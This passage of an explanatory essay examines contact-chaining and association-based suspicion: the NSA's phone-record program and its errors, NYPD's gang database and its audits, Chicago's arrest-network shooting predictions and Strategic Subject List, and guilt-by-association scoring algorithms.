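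The count of phone numbers is also evidence for this. Nineteen million numbers over 14 orders is about 1.4 million each, while two hops with 75 contacts per number would reach fewer than 6,000. The average number of records per order also rose about eightfold between 2016 and 2018, which is hard to explain by suspects having more friends. Some 2017 orders probably ran into 2018, but the most likely main cause is a few very busy numbers. Landau and Lubin concluded that the technical details of collection explain much of the totals, and that people should worry less about overcollection than about whether the program was useful.

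### Fifteen reports

In a second report, from February 2020, PCLOB said that the NSA had written 15 intelligence reports drawing on these records over four years. The NSA told the Board that this was "extremely low" and that a program of similar length and cost should have produced thousands or tens of thousands. One report followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. Most of the others concerned the communications of people with suspected terrorist ties, including a suspected recruiter for the Islamic State (ISIS).

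The FBI compared the reports with its own files. Eleven repeated information it already had, and two more contained information it had obtained through other legal process. After reading one of the remaining two, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action. Setzer (2020) reported in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA* that the other contained new information about a phone number US authorities already knew of, and the FBI opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

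Even that investigation does little to justify the second hop. According to PCLOB, the FBI opened it based on first-hop information from the program and information from another source. The FBI can get first-hop records with a grand jury subpoena, though it had not done so in this case. Nearly all the hundreds of millions of records came from requesting the second hop, and the public parts of the Board's report do not identify a case that depended on second-hop records.

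Fifteen reports is a small sample, and a report that duplicates the FBI's files can still be useful if it arrives first. But neither agency knew of any feedback from the time on whether any of the 15 reports had been useful.

### Wrong numbers

The two-step exchange with the phone companies also introduced a new source of error into the chains. Some of the first-hop data the companies sent was inaccurate, and the NSA used it to request second-hop records.

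Suppose the NSA asks a phone company for Adam's records, and the reply mistakenly lists the number of Zoe, who has never spoken to Adam. The NSA then asks every company for Zoe's calls and receives months of accurate records about her and everyone she has talked to. Because these records are accurate, nobody can tell that Zoe's branch doesn't belong in the chain unless they check her entry in the first reply against the actual activity on Adam's phone.

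An error at the second hop adds one wrong number to the results, but an error at the first hop also adds all of the wrong number's contacts, which can be thousands if that number is a hub. If one first-hop number in 75 had been wrong and the wrong numbers had belonged to ordinary phone users, about 5.8 million of the 434 million records in 2018 would have been about the wrong people. The actual error rate is not public. The NSA had no legal right to records like Zoe's, because the court had approved only the seed and its real contacts.

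In June 2018 the NSA announced that it had found "technical irregularities" and was deleting all the records it had collected under the program since 2015, because it could not separate the good ones from the bad. The faults also made its analysts hesitate to rely on the records alone. The *Washington Post* reported that the agency had not used the program since at least September 2018, while Setzer dates the suspension to early 2019. In 2019 the NSA deleted the records it still held.

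### The argument over its value

Some officials compared the bulk program to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The Board replied in 2014 that there had been plots and the program had given no warning of them, including the subway plot and the attempted bombings of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and of Times Square in 2010. Another defence was that learning that a foreign plot has no American connection lets investigators concentrate on other threats. This is true, but the absence of phone calls is weak evidence that two people are not in touch if they can use an app instead.

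The phone records became less useful over time. Landau and Lubin argue that the program suited the al-Qaeda of 2001, a centralised organisation whose members phoned one another. ISIS recruited widely and loosely, and by 2015 terrorists who used mobile phones were communicating through internet apps, so phone companies had no call detail records of those conversations. The NSA told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that phone metadata was unlikely to show a suspect's complete social network. On this account, the USA Freedom Act fixed the program's privacy rules after the program had lost most of its usefulness, and Landau and Lubin criticise Congress for not checking whether it still worked.

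The strongest evidence in favour of chaining comes from Britain, where David Anderson, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, argued in 2016 that bulk metadata was valuable. But the British powers covered internet communications as well as calls and texts, and Anderson said his findings should not cast doubt on the Board's conclusions about Section 215. Both conclusions can be right if the value of chaining depends on how much of suspects' communication the data covers.

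In December 2013, a review group appointed by Obama supported the critics, finding that the bulk program was "not essential to preventing attacks". The libertarian Cato Institute cited that finding when it urged Congress to end the replacement program too. In a separate statement in PCLOB's 2020 report, Board members noted that the FBI had found the new program's reports largely redundant, and they attributed part of the problem to changes in technology.

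The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the authority permanently, which would have allowed the NSA to restart the program. Senior members of both parties wanted to end it, according to the trade publication FCW. Congress had already extended the deadline from December 2019 to March 15, 2020, and the authority expired when that date passed without a renewal.

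## How does a gang database turn acquaintance into membership?

Police officers conclude that someone belongs to a gang partly from the people that person associates with. A gang database keeps that conclusion visible to other officers for years, whereas most people whose numbers turned up in the NSA's chains drew no further interest.

The best-documented example is the Criminal Group Database, which the New York City Police Department (NYPD) has kept since 2013. It listed 16,141 people as active gang members in December 2022, according to the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Investigation into NYPD's Criminal Group Database* (2023). The NYPD's chief of detectives told the city council in 2018 that the old hierarchical gangs had splintered into small "crews" that fought each other, and that the database helped the police keep track of them. If someone shoots a member of one crew, officers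 who know its rivals can guess where the retaliation will happen and go there first. The database also preserves knowledge that would otherwise be lost when a detective retires.

### The entry rules

Until October 2023, an NYPD officer could propose someone for the gang database based on one strong sign or two weaker ones. The signs below come from the department's 2021 policy, as Cogan (2025) quotes it in *Memorandum Decision and Order*, a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the database.

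| Sign | What it rests on | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting membership to an officer | The person's own statement | Yes |
| Admitting membership on social media | Words, symbols, pictures or colours in posts | Yes |
| Reasonable belief, plus two independent sources who call the person a member | Other people's judgment | Yes |
| Frequent presence at a known gang location | Places | No |
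| Association with known gang members | Company | No |
| Posts with known members while holding gang paraphernalia | Company and posts | No |
| Gang-related documents | Possessions | No |
| Gang-related scars or tattoos | Appearance | No |
| Frequently wearing gang colours and using gang hand signs | Clothing and gestures | No |
| "Other" | Anything | No |

A person can show any of these signs without having committed a crime or being suspected of one. The NYPD also lacked a consistent definition of the groups, according to LatinoJustice's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), which three men on the list filed to start the lawsuit. One internal document defined a crew as people associating together, such as a "company, set, team, dance group, gang, etc." Training materials listed twelve colours as gang colours, including black, white, blue and grey.

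The most common reason for an entry was self-admission, which officers cited 10,326 times. The chief of detectives agreed in 2018 that people don't generally say yes when an officer asks whether they are in a gang. Many of the admissions came from social media. The inspector general found entries where the admission was the use of certain emojis or a photograph of the person with known gang members. A single post could therefore count for more than two of the weaker signs, even when it was no stronger as evidence.

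Of the 16,141 people, 7,104 were on the list because of strong signs alone, another 7,104 because of both kinds, and 1,933 because of weaker signs alone. (The inspector general's text gives 1,099 for the last group, but only the figure in the accompanying table adds up to the total.)

The NYPD dropped the weaker signs in October 2023, but LatinoJustice's complaint alleges that it neither removed the people it had listed that way nor audited their entries. The NYPD's current policy, *Criminal Group Database* (2026), still requires either a self-admission, which can be on social media, or two independent sources. The officer proposing the entry no longer counts as a source and must supply a written explanation with supporting documents. Officers must enter people by hand. An earlier draft said that the database does not use artificial intelligence, but the NYPD deleted this from the final version,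 explaining that commenters had pointed out that the term has no standard definition.

The inspector general compared the policies of more than three dozen police departments and found New York's entry rules similar to those of other big cities. California has stricter entry rules for CalGang, the database its police forces share. Officers there may not list a child under 13, and before listing an older minor, they must send the evidence to the minor and a parent, who can contest it.

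### From a photograph to an entry

Sam is 15 and lives in a public housing complex. He posts a photograph of himself and some friends at the basketball court outside his building. One of the friends, Omar, is in the database, so under the old rules Sam counts as associating with a known gang member. The police also regard the whole complex as a gang location, and Sam is often there because it is his home. Those two signs are enough for an officer to list him.

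The inspector general found two children whose entries rested partly on their frequent presence at gang locations, which were the housing complexes where they lived. Officers had marked entire complexes, and sometimes whole police precincts, as gang locations. One complex in the Bronx has about 5,000 residents, according to LatinoJustice. An NYPD representative said in an interview that writing "Happy Birthday" on a gang member's Facebook page could be enough to count as association, and the inspector general saw several entries in which being Facebook friends was enough.

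Theo lives in the same complex as Sam and plays basketball with him. He has never met Omar. Before Sam's entry, Theo had one sign against him, his address. Now he also associates with a known gang member, so an officer can list him too. The inspector general warned that an officer could use a person's new entry as grounds for listing their associates, as long as each associate showed one more sign.

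This is contact-chaining without a limit on hops. An NSA analyst who started from Omar would have reached Theo at the second hop and had to stop at the third. In the database each person becomes a new seed on entry, so the chain can continue for as long as officers keep adding friends. It can also get less accurate as it grows. Suppose that half of the friends whom officers list because of a real gang member are members themselves, but only one in twenty of those listed because of someone who isn't. Starting from Omar, who really is a member, half of the first new entries are correct. Among the friends listed because of those entries, the correct share is

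(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 28 percent

and one step further out it is about 17 percent. Nothing in the paperwork would reveal the decline, because every form cites an association with a known gang member.

Theo's friendship with Sam is no longer a formal reason to list Theo. But officers may still list Sam because of his photograph if they treat it as a self-admission, as they did in some of the entries the inspector general read. According to the complaint, the old signs have survived in this way under another name. Requiring two sources should help if the sources are independent. If a school safety agent and a detective both believe Sam is in a gang because the same patrol officer told them so, the police have only one source.

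### What the auditors found

The inspector general drew a sample of 494 entries from 2018 to 2022 and read the forms behind them.

| What the inspector general checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries relying on two sources | 37 of 136 named one source or none |
| Forms citing known associates | Fewer than a third gave enough detail; 30 percent named a particular gang member |
| Entries past their review date | 179 of 494 had not had a review |
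| Reviews completed | 18 of 211 were on time |
| Separate people at each level of approval | About 10 percent of entries broke this rule |

Some forms contained a single sentence asking for a named person to be added to a named gang. Most forms that cited tattoos did not describe them. A separate review of 19 children whom officers listed at 13 or 14 found that in seven cases the same person had nominated the child and approved the nomination. Sixteen of the 19 files mentioned arrests that a court had sealed, which New York law generally bars the police from using. In earlier years the database had included two children aged 11 and five aged 12, whom the NYPD has since taken off the active list.

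The sample probably makes the database as a whole look better documented than it is, because all 494 entries date from after 2018, when the NYPD began asking officers for fuller explanations. The inspector general had first drawn entries going back to 2013 and found that many had hardly any explanation.

A label can still be right when its explanation is missing, because a detective may know that someone belongs to a gang and fill in the form badly. The NYPD's best evidence that its list is not arbitrary is that 90 percent of the people on it in 2018 had at least one felony arrest, and half had been arrested for robbery. But an arrest is not a conviction, and neither shows gang membership. The audit measured how well officers supported their entries, and the people who approved those entries relied on the same inadequate forms.

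Audits of other lists found similar faults. In 2016 California's state auditor reported that CalGang included people whose recorded birth dates made them less than a year old when the police listed them, many of them for admitting that they were gang members. The dates were presumably typing errors that nobody had caught. Chicago's inspector general found in 2019 that the police had labelled many people as gang members without recording a reason, and that those people had no way to contest the label. London's Metropolitan Police kept a Gangs Matrix that scored people by the risk of violence they posed. The UK's Information Commissioner ruled in 2018 that the matrix broke data protection law, partly because it did not clearly distinguish gang members from victims of gang crime.

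Carelessness could explain some false entries in a gang database, but others may be deliberate. In 2020, Los Angeles prosecutors charged several police officers with falsifying the cards they filled in after stopping people, by recording admissions of gang membership that were never made. A reviewer who checked only that the card existed and had the right box ticked would have approved such an entry.

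### Staying on the list

Under the NYPD's rules, gang database entries are due for review after two years for minors and three for adults. In 2023, one detective handled the reviews and had 400 to 450 entries to get through on a typical day, which allows about a minute each over an eight-hour shift.

The reviews did not repeat the original test. More than 90 percent of the renewals in the sample were based on contact with the police since the last review, such as an arrest, a warrant or parole. The NYPD said only gang-related contact counted, but it had no written list of what qualified, and the forms often did not explain what had happened. Some people stayed in the database because their social media accounts were still online. At least three minors stayed because their entries were less than three years old, although the limit for minors was two years.

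Relying on police contact creates a feedback loop. If officers stop Sam more often because he is on the list, he is more likely to have the kind of contact that keeps him there, whether or not he was ever in a gang. The current policy weakens this loop by requiring the NYPD to remove anyone who has not been arrested for a violent, weapons or gang-related crime, unless the person is on parole or probation or in custody at the time of the review. Arrests still depend partly on whom officers choose to stop and search, though victims usually report violent crimes.

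People had to find out about an entry before they could challenge it. The NYPD did not notify them, and by August 2022 it had rejected all 423 appeals that the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, had filed after requests for this information were refused. The department became more open that autumn, after several people sued. Its current policy requires officers to tell a minor's parents within 60 days unless that would interfere with an investigation.

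### Why the list is almost entirely Black and Hispanic

In December 2022, 99 percent of the people on New York's active list were Black or Hispanic, compared with about 49 percent of the city's residents. By February 2025 the list had shrunk to 13,212 people, of whom 98.58 percent were Black or Hispanic, according to LatinoJustice. The chief of detectives had already called the disparity extreme in 2018.

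The NYPD says the list reflects who joins violent street gangs. It gave the inspector general statistics showing that most of the people who commit violent street crime in New York, and most of their victims, are Black or Hispanic. On this view, the police look for gangs where shootings and robberies happen, and a list that matched the city's racial makeup would be inaccurate.

The plaintiffs say the database's composition results from choices about whom to look for. Their complaint alleges that the database leaves out white groups with criminal records, including the far-right Proud Boys and Russian and Albanian crime organisations. The complaint also reproduces training slides that treat "Mexican" tattoos and attendance at the Puerto Rican Day Parade as possible signs of gang membership. Officials have acknowledged that the NYPD does not list everyone who meets the criteria, so officers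 have to choose whom to add. The department says it tracks organised crime groups differently because their crimes cross borders and the investigations involve federal agencies.

The overall percentage can't show whether the list is biased, since an accurate list of street gangs could also be very lopsided. By the inspector general's figures, 12 percent of the Black people on the list were there on the weaker signs alone, against 11 percent of the Hispanic people and 9 percent of the white people. So officers do not seem to have used noticeably thinner evidence for the Black New Yorkers they listed, though there were only 104 white people to compare. But these figures don't help much with the plaintiffs' main point, which is about people who were never listed. Testing that would take a sample of white and Black New Yorkers with similar arrests, friends and posts, and a count of how many in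 each group the police had listed, which neither side has published.

Whichever explanation is right, the mistakes fall almost entirely on Black and Hispanic people. If one in ten of the Black and Hispanic entries in 2022 was an error, about 1,600 people were wrongly listed, compared with 104 if every white entry was an error.

### What the label does afterwards

Under NYPD policy, an entry is "simply an investigative lead" and does not by itself justify a stop or an arrest. But a lead has no effect until someone has checked it, while a database entry appears whenever an officer looks up the person's name. In 2023 all 33,763 uniformed NYPD officers could see which gang a person supposedly belonged to, but only about 10,000 could open the forms that gave the reasons. If an officer without access to the forms stopped Sam, that officer would know as little about Sam's entry as the officer who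 stopped Adam's sister Beth knew about hers.

The inspector general found no evidence that being on the list had harmed anyone, but also explained why such evidence would be hard to find. Most people did not know they were on it. Precincts also keep their own gang records, so an officer who treats someone as a gang member may not be relying on the database. Measuring the harm would require following listed people over time and separating the effect of the label from that of, say, an earlier conviction, which the inspector general did not attempt.

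The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives individual accounts from the plaintiffs, Devone Rice, Tyzjay Davis and Quamari McAllister, who all say they have never belonged to a criminal group. Rice says officers arrested him for jaywalking in September 2023 and held him for about five hours, during which gang detectives questioned him about other matters. The charge was dismissed. Davis left for North Carolina after a relative saw his picture among those of supposed gang members on a board outside a police station. McAllister, an emergency medical technician, was a passenger in a car that officers pulled over and then said smelled of marijuana. He says they found his name in the database, searched his pockets but not the driver's, and held him for twelve hours over a pocketknife. That charge was also dismissed.

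The city called the case "highly speculative" and asked the court to dismiss it, as Lowrey (2025) reported in *NYPD Urges Dismissal Of Racial Bias Suit Over Gang List*. It also argued that the claim assumed nobody on the list was really in a gang. In December 2025, Judge Brian Cogan let the case against the city continue and answered that gang members also have rights. At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling does not confirm them. Cogan doubted that the database had caused the stops McAllister described, though on McAllister's account it affected what officers did after stopping him. He also put off deciding whether the three men could represent everyone on the list. The case was ongoing in October 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Plantiffs 1-3 v. The City of New York*.

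Advocacy groups worry that the label also leads to higher bail, worse plea offers and longer sentences. In New York its formal role in court is small. Belonging to a gang is not a crime under state law, and a database entry is not admissible evidence. Prosecutors can use gang ties to explain a motive, but they have to prove those ties with other evidence. Prosecutors interviewed by the inspector general said they made little use of the database and would check anything they found there. The label may still have informal influence. One person in the database told the inspector general that prosecutors had called them a gang member during plea negotiations and pressed them for information about gangs. The case was dismissed, and the inspector general could not establish whether the claim came from the database. The stakes are higher in states such as California, where a judge can add years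 to the sentence for a felony committed to benefit a gang.

Immigration cases can be decided on weaker evidence than criminal trials. The NYPD says it does not share the database for immigration enforcement, although it may confirm that someone is on the list to agencies working with it on a gang investigation. Immigration courts have used other cities' records. The inspector general cited *Ortiz v. Garland* (2022), in which a federal appeals court set aside the denial of asylum to a young man from El Salvador. The immigration judge had relied on a Boston police database that gave people points towards gang membership. The young man had received points largely because officers had seen him with other young men they believed were members. The appeals court found that the evidence in the case did not justify the weight the judge had given the database.

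### Tren de Aragua

In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport Venezuelans whom it accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison. Immigration officers had a scoring guide for deciding who was a member. It gave points for criminal convictions and admitting membership, but also for tattoos, clothing, living with known members and appearing in group photographs with them. Anyone with enough points counted as a member. The guide closely resembled New York's old rules, except that the result could be deportation rather than an entry in a database.

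The government flew planeloads of Venezuelans to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, some under the 1798 law and others under ordinary immigration law. Reporters checked the men's names and found that most had no criminal convictions in the United States. A gang member can have a clean record, but the case against many of these men must have rested on something other than a US conviction, and they had no real opportunity to ask what it was. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the government must give people notice and a chance to go to court before deporting them under the 1798 law. In June a federal judge, James Boasberg, wrote that there was significant evidence that many of the men in the Salvadoran prison had no connection to the gang. They stayed there until July, when El Salvador sent them to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange.

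## Do arrest networks predict who will be shot?

Predictions about who will be shot are easier to check than gang databases, because gang membership is partly a matter of opinion. Andrew Papachristos, a sociologist who studies gun violence in Chicago, linked people whom the police had arrested together and tested whether those links could predict shootings. As a group, people close to a shooting victim in the network face a much higher risk of being shot than other people with arrest records. But when Chicago's police used the idea to make a list of individuals, 402 of the 405 people killed in the following year were not on the list, and some officers seem to have used it to look for suspects.

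### Building a network from arrests

A co-offending network links two people if the police have arrested them together. Suppose the police arrest Luis, Nate and Pete in March for breaking into a car, and Pete and Ray in June for selling drugs. The March arrest links Luis, Nate and Pete to one another, and the June arrest links Pete to Ray. If someone shoots Ray in October, Pete is one hop from a victim, and Luis and Nate are two hops away, even if they have never heard of Ray. Researchers call this closeness to victims "exposure to gun violence". A person's exposure increases with the number of victims nearby in the network, and some models also factor in how recent the shootings were.

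A joint arrest is usually stronger evidence of a relationship than a phone call, because people often call others they barely know, such as a car mechanic. But the network contains only what the police recorded. If Ray's closest friend has never been arrested, the friend does not appear in it. If Nate was just standing near the car, he is still linked to the people arrested with him. *EBK* (2024), a study of Chicago gangs based on social media, warns that errors and gaps in police databases can distort research on how violence spreads.

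In one Chicago neighbourhood, 41 percent of homicide victims belonged to a small part of the network, according to Chicago magazine's *How Violence Cascades Through Chicago*. The risk of being killed rose steeply with closeness to earlier victims. The reach of this effect is less certain. *A Rule-Based Model for Victim Prediction* (2020) follows links out to three hops, citing criminological research that found more violent offending among people with a violent contact three hops away.

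### Shootings as contagion

The best-known study is Green, Horel and Papachristos's 2017 paper, *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence*. It used Chicago police records from 2006 to 2014, which covered about 1.2 million arrests of 462,516 people and 16,399 gunshot injuries and deaths. The study focused on the largest connected part of the co-offending network, which contained 138,163 people. About 7 percent of them were shot during those years.

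The researchers used a Hawkes process, a type of model also applied to earthquakes and their aftershocks, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of others. In simplified form:

risk to a person on a given day = seasonal risk + the sum, over earlier victims, of (closeness to the victim × recency of the shooting)

Suppose that on the day someone shoots Pete, the seasonal part of his risk is 1 in 100,000 and the part due to Ray's shooting is 3 in 100,000. The model would then attribute Pete's shooting mainly to contagion and treat Ray as his "infector".

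By this method, Green and colleagues attributed 7,016 shootings, or 63 percent, to contagion. The average gap between a shooting and the earlier one it was attributed to was 125 days, and the median was 83. If each of the remaining shootings started its own chain, there were about 4,100 chains, and 680 of them spread to anyone else. The largest contained 469 people.

They also tested the model as a forecast by ranking everyone in the network by risk for each day. The riskiest 1 percent included 6.5 percent of the victims when the model combined contagion with demographic information, and 4.3 percent when it used demographics alone. The network had about 0.9 shootings per 100 people a year, so a group with 6.5 times the usual risk would have about six. That risk is very high, but about 94 of every 100 people in the group would not be shot that year.

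Even this forecast is too optimistic. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, pointed out that the network included joint arrests made after the day of the prediction. The researchers who built the model also tested it on the same data they had used to fit it.

### Contagion or similar friends?

Ray's shooting might have led to Pete's, if Pete tried to take revenge, for example. But Pete and Ray both sold drugs, which is dangerous in itself and may be how they met. The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. Pete and Ray may also have faced the same danger, such as a feud between their crew and another.

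Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that such data cannot separate these explanations without strong assumptions. Researchers could try to control for everything that makes people become friends, but according to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), network datasets very rarely contain enough information for that.

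Green and colleagues based their case for contagion partly on timing. If two associates were at risk only because they both lived dangerously, both might get shot, but there would be no reason for one shooting to follow soon after the other. The researchers also ran experiments to test whether homophily and shared conditions could account for the data, and concluded that they could not. This rules out the possibility that contagion plays no part, but it does not establish the figure of 63 percent. Similarity, shared danger and contagion could all contribute, and the only other source of risk in the contagion model varied with the season. A feud lasting from June to October would endanger a whole group of friends, and the model would probably count many of the resulting shootings as contagion.

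*Is Gun Violence Contagious?* (Loeffler and Flaxman, 2016) applied the same kind of model to gunfire detected by microphones in Washington, D.C., and got a much lower figure. It allowed the background risk to vary by place and time, and estimated that earlier gunfire had triggered only 13 percent of the 9,410 incidents, typically within about ten minutes and 126 metres. That looks more like people shooting back in a gunfight than like an epidemic.

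The two results do not directly contradict each other. Microphones record where a gun went off but not who fired it or at whom, so a revenge shooting across town three months later would have counted as background in Washington. But the comparison shows how much the share attributed to contagion depends on what researchers measure and what they treat as background.

Someone deciding whom to help after Ray's shooting may not need to know the cause at first, because Pete is in more danger either way. The cause matters more when deciding how to help. Counselling Pete might prevent a revenge shooting, but it would not end a feud that others are pursuing.

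### Chicago's list of 426 people

The Chicago Police Department began using risk models in 2012, and the program received $3.8 million in federal grants over its life. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the models, and the results became known as the Strategic Subject List, or "heat list".

The first version ran a simple contact chain in reverse. It started from each person with an arrest record and counted the joint arrests over the past five years that led to a later homicide victim in one or two hops, giving recent arrests more weight. The predicted risk rose at an increasing rate with the number of links. For some people it was thousands of times the general public's, which probably reflected the formula more than their actual risk, so the developers capped the score at "500+". Police staff then adjusted the list using their own intelligence, and in March 2013 sent district commanders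 426 names.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared homicides over the following year among four groups:

| Group | People | Homicide victims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 1 in 142 |
| At least one link to a homicide victim | 17,754 | 64 | 1 in 277 |
| Arrest record but no such link | 855,527 | 253 | 1 in 3,400 |
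| No arrest record | about 2 million | 85 | about 1 in 24,000 |

People linked to a victim were about twelve times more likely to be killed than other people with arrest records. But five out of six victims had no such link, and more than 99 percent of the people on the list survived the year.

To find out whether the list protected anyone, the researchers compared the people on it with others who had similar scores, arrest records and backgrounds. They could do this because the police had not simply chosen the people with the highest scores. The people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than the others. Homicides in Chicago fell that year, but they had been falling before the list existed.

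The one clear difference was in arrests for shootings. Nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group, and after further statistical adjustment the listed people were 2.88 times more likely to be arrested for one. They were not significantly more likely to be arrested in general, though they had more recorded contact with the police. The numbers are small and dates were missing for almost half of the shootings, so the study cannot completely rule out that the list somehow provoked violence. A more likely explanation is that officers looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting, as the police told the researchers.

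The model was built to predict victims, but commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. More than two thirds of the 48 presentations the researchers watched at police management meetings never mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to make contact with the people on it. If Pete was on the list because he was in danger, an officer might have visited him, and he might then have become a suspect when someone else was shot.

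### From 426 names to 400,000

The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that the findings were no longer relevant because the current version, the fifth, was more than three times as accurate. That version was almost a different method:

| Version | Arrest-network inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (list issued in 2013) | Joint-arrest links to homicide victims, one and two hops away | None |
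| 5 (scores from 2016) | None | Age at latest arrest; times shot; times assaulted; arrests for violence, weapons and drugs; trend in criminal activity; gang affiliation |
| 6 (from January 2019) | None listed by the inspector general | As version 5, without drug arrests and gang affiliation |

The table is based on the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The last version may still have used networks in another form. In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, describes a step that gave similar scores to people with many joint arrests.

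The fifth version also scored far more people. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, got a score, while a gunshot victim who had never been arrested did not. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, analysed the 398,684 scores the city released after a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*. The police said a score of 250 or more would draw their attention, and 287,404 people had scores above that level, in a city with some 12,000 officers. Age accounted for about 89 percent of the variation in the scores, so the model mostly ranked people by how young they were.

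The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. Every officer and the sheriff's office could see them, although police staff had told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. From 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports. One district commander guessed that 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said all of them were. The figure in the police's own data was 16 percent.

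A high score could also help put someone forward for a visit from police and social workers, who warned the person about the penalties for violence and offered help. Under police rules, people who had been visited could face harsher charges if they were arrested again. The scores counted arrests that had never led to a conviction, so a dismissed case could contribute to a tougher charge later. The police shut the program down on November 1, 2019, having never obtained a copy of the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology.

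### Los Angeles and New Orleans

Los Angeles ran a cruder version called Operation LASER. Analysts gave people points for arrests, gang affiliation, probation or parole, and recent police contacts, so a mistaken gang label or frequent stops could raise a person's score. Each of the city's 21 police areas then listed its top twelve "chronic offenders" for officers to look out for. The police dropped the lists in August 2018. The department's inspector general later found that 44 percent of the people on them had no more than one arrest for a violent crime, according to Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019).

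New Orleans stayed closer to network analysis. From 2012, the data-analysis company Palantir helped the city's police trace ties between people and pick out those likely to be involved in gang violence, as attackers or victims. Few people outside the city government and the police knew about the work until *The Verge*, a technology publication, reported on it in 2018. The city let the arrangement end soon afterwards.

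### Why a real pattern made a poor list

The main reason is that even in a violent city, homicide is so rare that a twelvefold increase in risk leaves a person very unlikely to be killed within a year. Predicting all gunshot injuries is easier because there are more of them. Heller and colleagues did this for Chicago with a machine learning model that used more than 1,400 pieces of information about each person, and tested it on a later period than the one it was trained on. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) were shot within 18 months. That is 106 times the rate for the whole city, and far better than the police's first list had managed. But the other 417 were not shot, and the 83 were only 2 percent of the city's victims.

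A longer list finds more victims but is wrong more often. Among the 4,244 people at highest risk, 11.5 percent were shot. A third of the victims had too little recent contact with the police to get a prediction, so no list drawn from police records would have found every victim.

Heller and colleagues also found that their model did about as well without any information about people's contacts, especially on longer lists. When they removed people's own arrests instead, it identified 432 victims among the top 4,244 people rather than 486. This is probably because the two kinds of information overlap. The people on Chicago's first list had an average of about 19 arrests, and someone arrested that often will tend to have been arrested alongside people who later get shot.

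Another problem was that Chicago's scores went more than two years without an update. In the contagion study, half of the "infected" victims were shot within 83 days of the earlier shooting, so a warning that Pete is in danger is most useful in the weeks after Ray's shooting. Hollywood also argues that the scores gave too little information to act on, because people are at high risk for very different reasons. A man whose gambling debts have made him a target needs different help from a man planning a revenge shooting.

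### Help for likely victims

Papachristos and his colleagues had never proposed a list of suspects. Green and colleagues recommended offering likely victims social services and said this should not mean more police surveillance. Papachristos told Chicago magazine that outreach and trauma workers could use the three or four months after a shooting to help the people around the victim.

One argument for this approach is that mistakes do less harm. If a city offers a job or counselling to someone who was never going to be shot, it wastes a place on a program but probably doesn't hurt the person, whereas unneeded police attention can do real harm. Heller and colleagues estimated that halving the risk for the 500 people at the top of their list would be worth up to $190,900 per person. They also warned against using a model that predicts victims to choose police targets, because nobody has shown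 that it identifies the people who will do the shooting.

The police can also offer help themselves through focused deterrence, in which they warn a small number of high-risk people directly and offer them support. Most evaluations of such programs found clear reductions in violence, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*. But Saunders and colleagues noted that police and community members had chosen the participants without a predictive model, and that the studies nearly always measured crime in the area rather than what happened to the participants.

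The best test of using predictions to offer help is READI Chicago, which gave men an 18-month job and cognitive behavioural therapy. A predictive model related to Heller's chose some of the men, and outreach workers or prison, jail and parole staff referred the others. The organisers did not share the names with the police. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports on 2,456 men who were randomly assigned to be offered a place or to be in a control group. The control group suffered 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men, so the program had found people in serious danger.

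The main outcome, an index of serious violence that covered both victims and arrests, did not change significantly. But among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and victimisations by 45 percent, according to the *READI Policy brief*. The UChicago Crime Lab's later *READI Qualitative Report* (2025) still cites the trial for the program's effects.

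The men chosen by the model alone benefited less. But among the men referred by outreach workers, the improvement came from those the model also rated as high-risk. Heller and colleagues suggest that outreach workers could tell who was likely to accept help, which police records don't show, while the model identified which of those men were in the most danger.

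## What changes when a model learns which contacts look suspicious?

A rule such as "within two hops" produces a list and treats everyone on it alike. A score ranks people, so investigators can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. Chicago's models scored people largely on their own arrest records. Other methods score the links themselves, either by spreading suspicion from known suspects to their contacts with a fixed formula or by learning from past cases which patterns of contact look suspicious. Intelligence agencies have used scores to choose whom to watch and, according to Israeli intelligence officers, whom to bomb.

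### Guilt by association as an algorithm

In computer science, "guilt by association" is a family of algorithms that start from a few people with known labels, such as "fraudster" or "honest", and estimate everyone else's label from the people they are connected to.

The simplest is label propagation. In one version, known suspects keep a score of 1 and everyone else starts at 0. The computer then repeatedly updates each unlabelled person's score:

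new score = d × (sum of the contacts' scores ÷ number of contacts)

The damping factor d, between 0 and 1, makes suspicion scores fall with distance from a suspect. Without it, everyone with any path to a suspect would score 1, unless the police had also labelled some people innocent.

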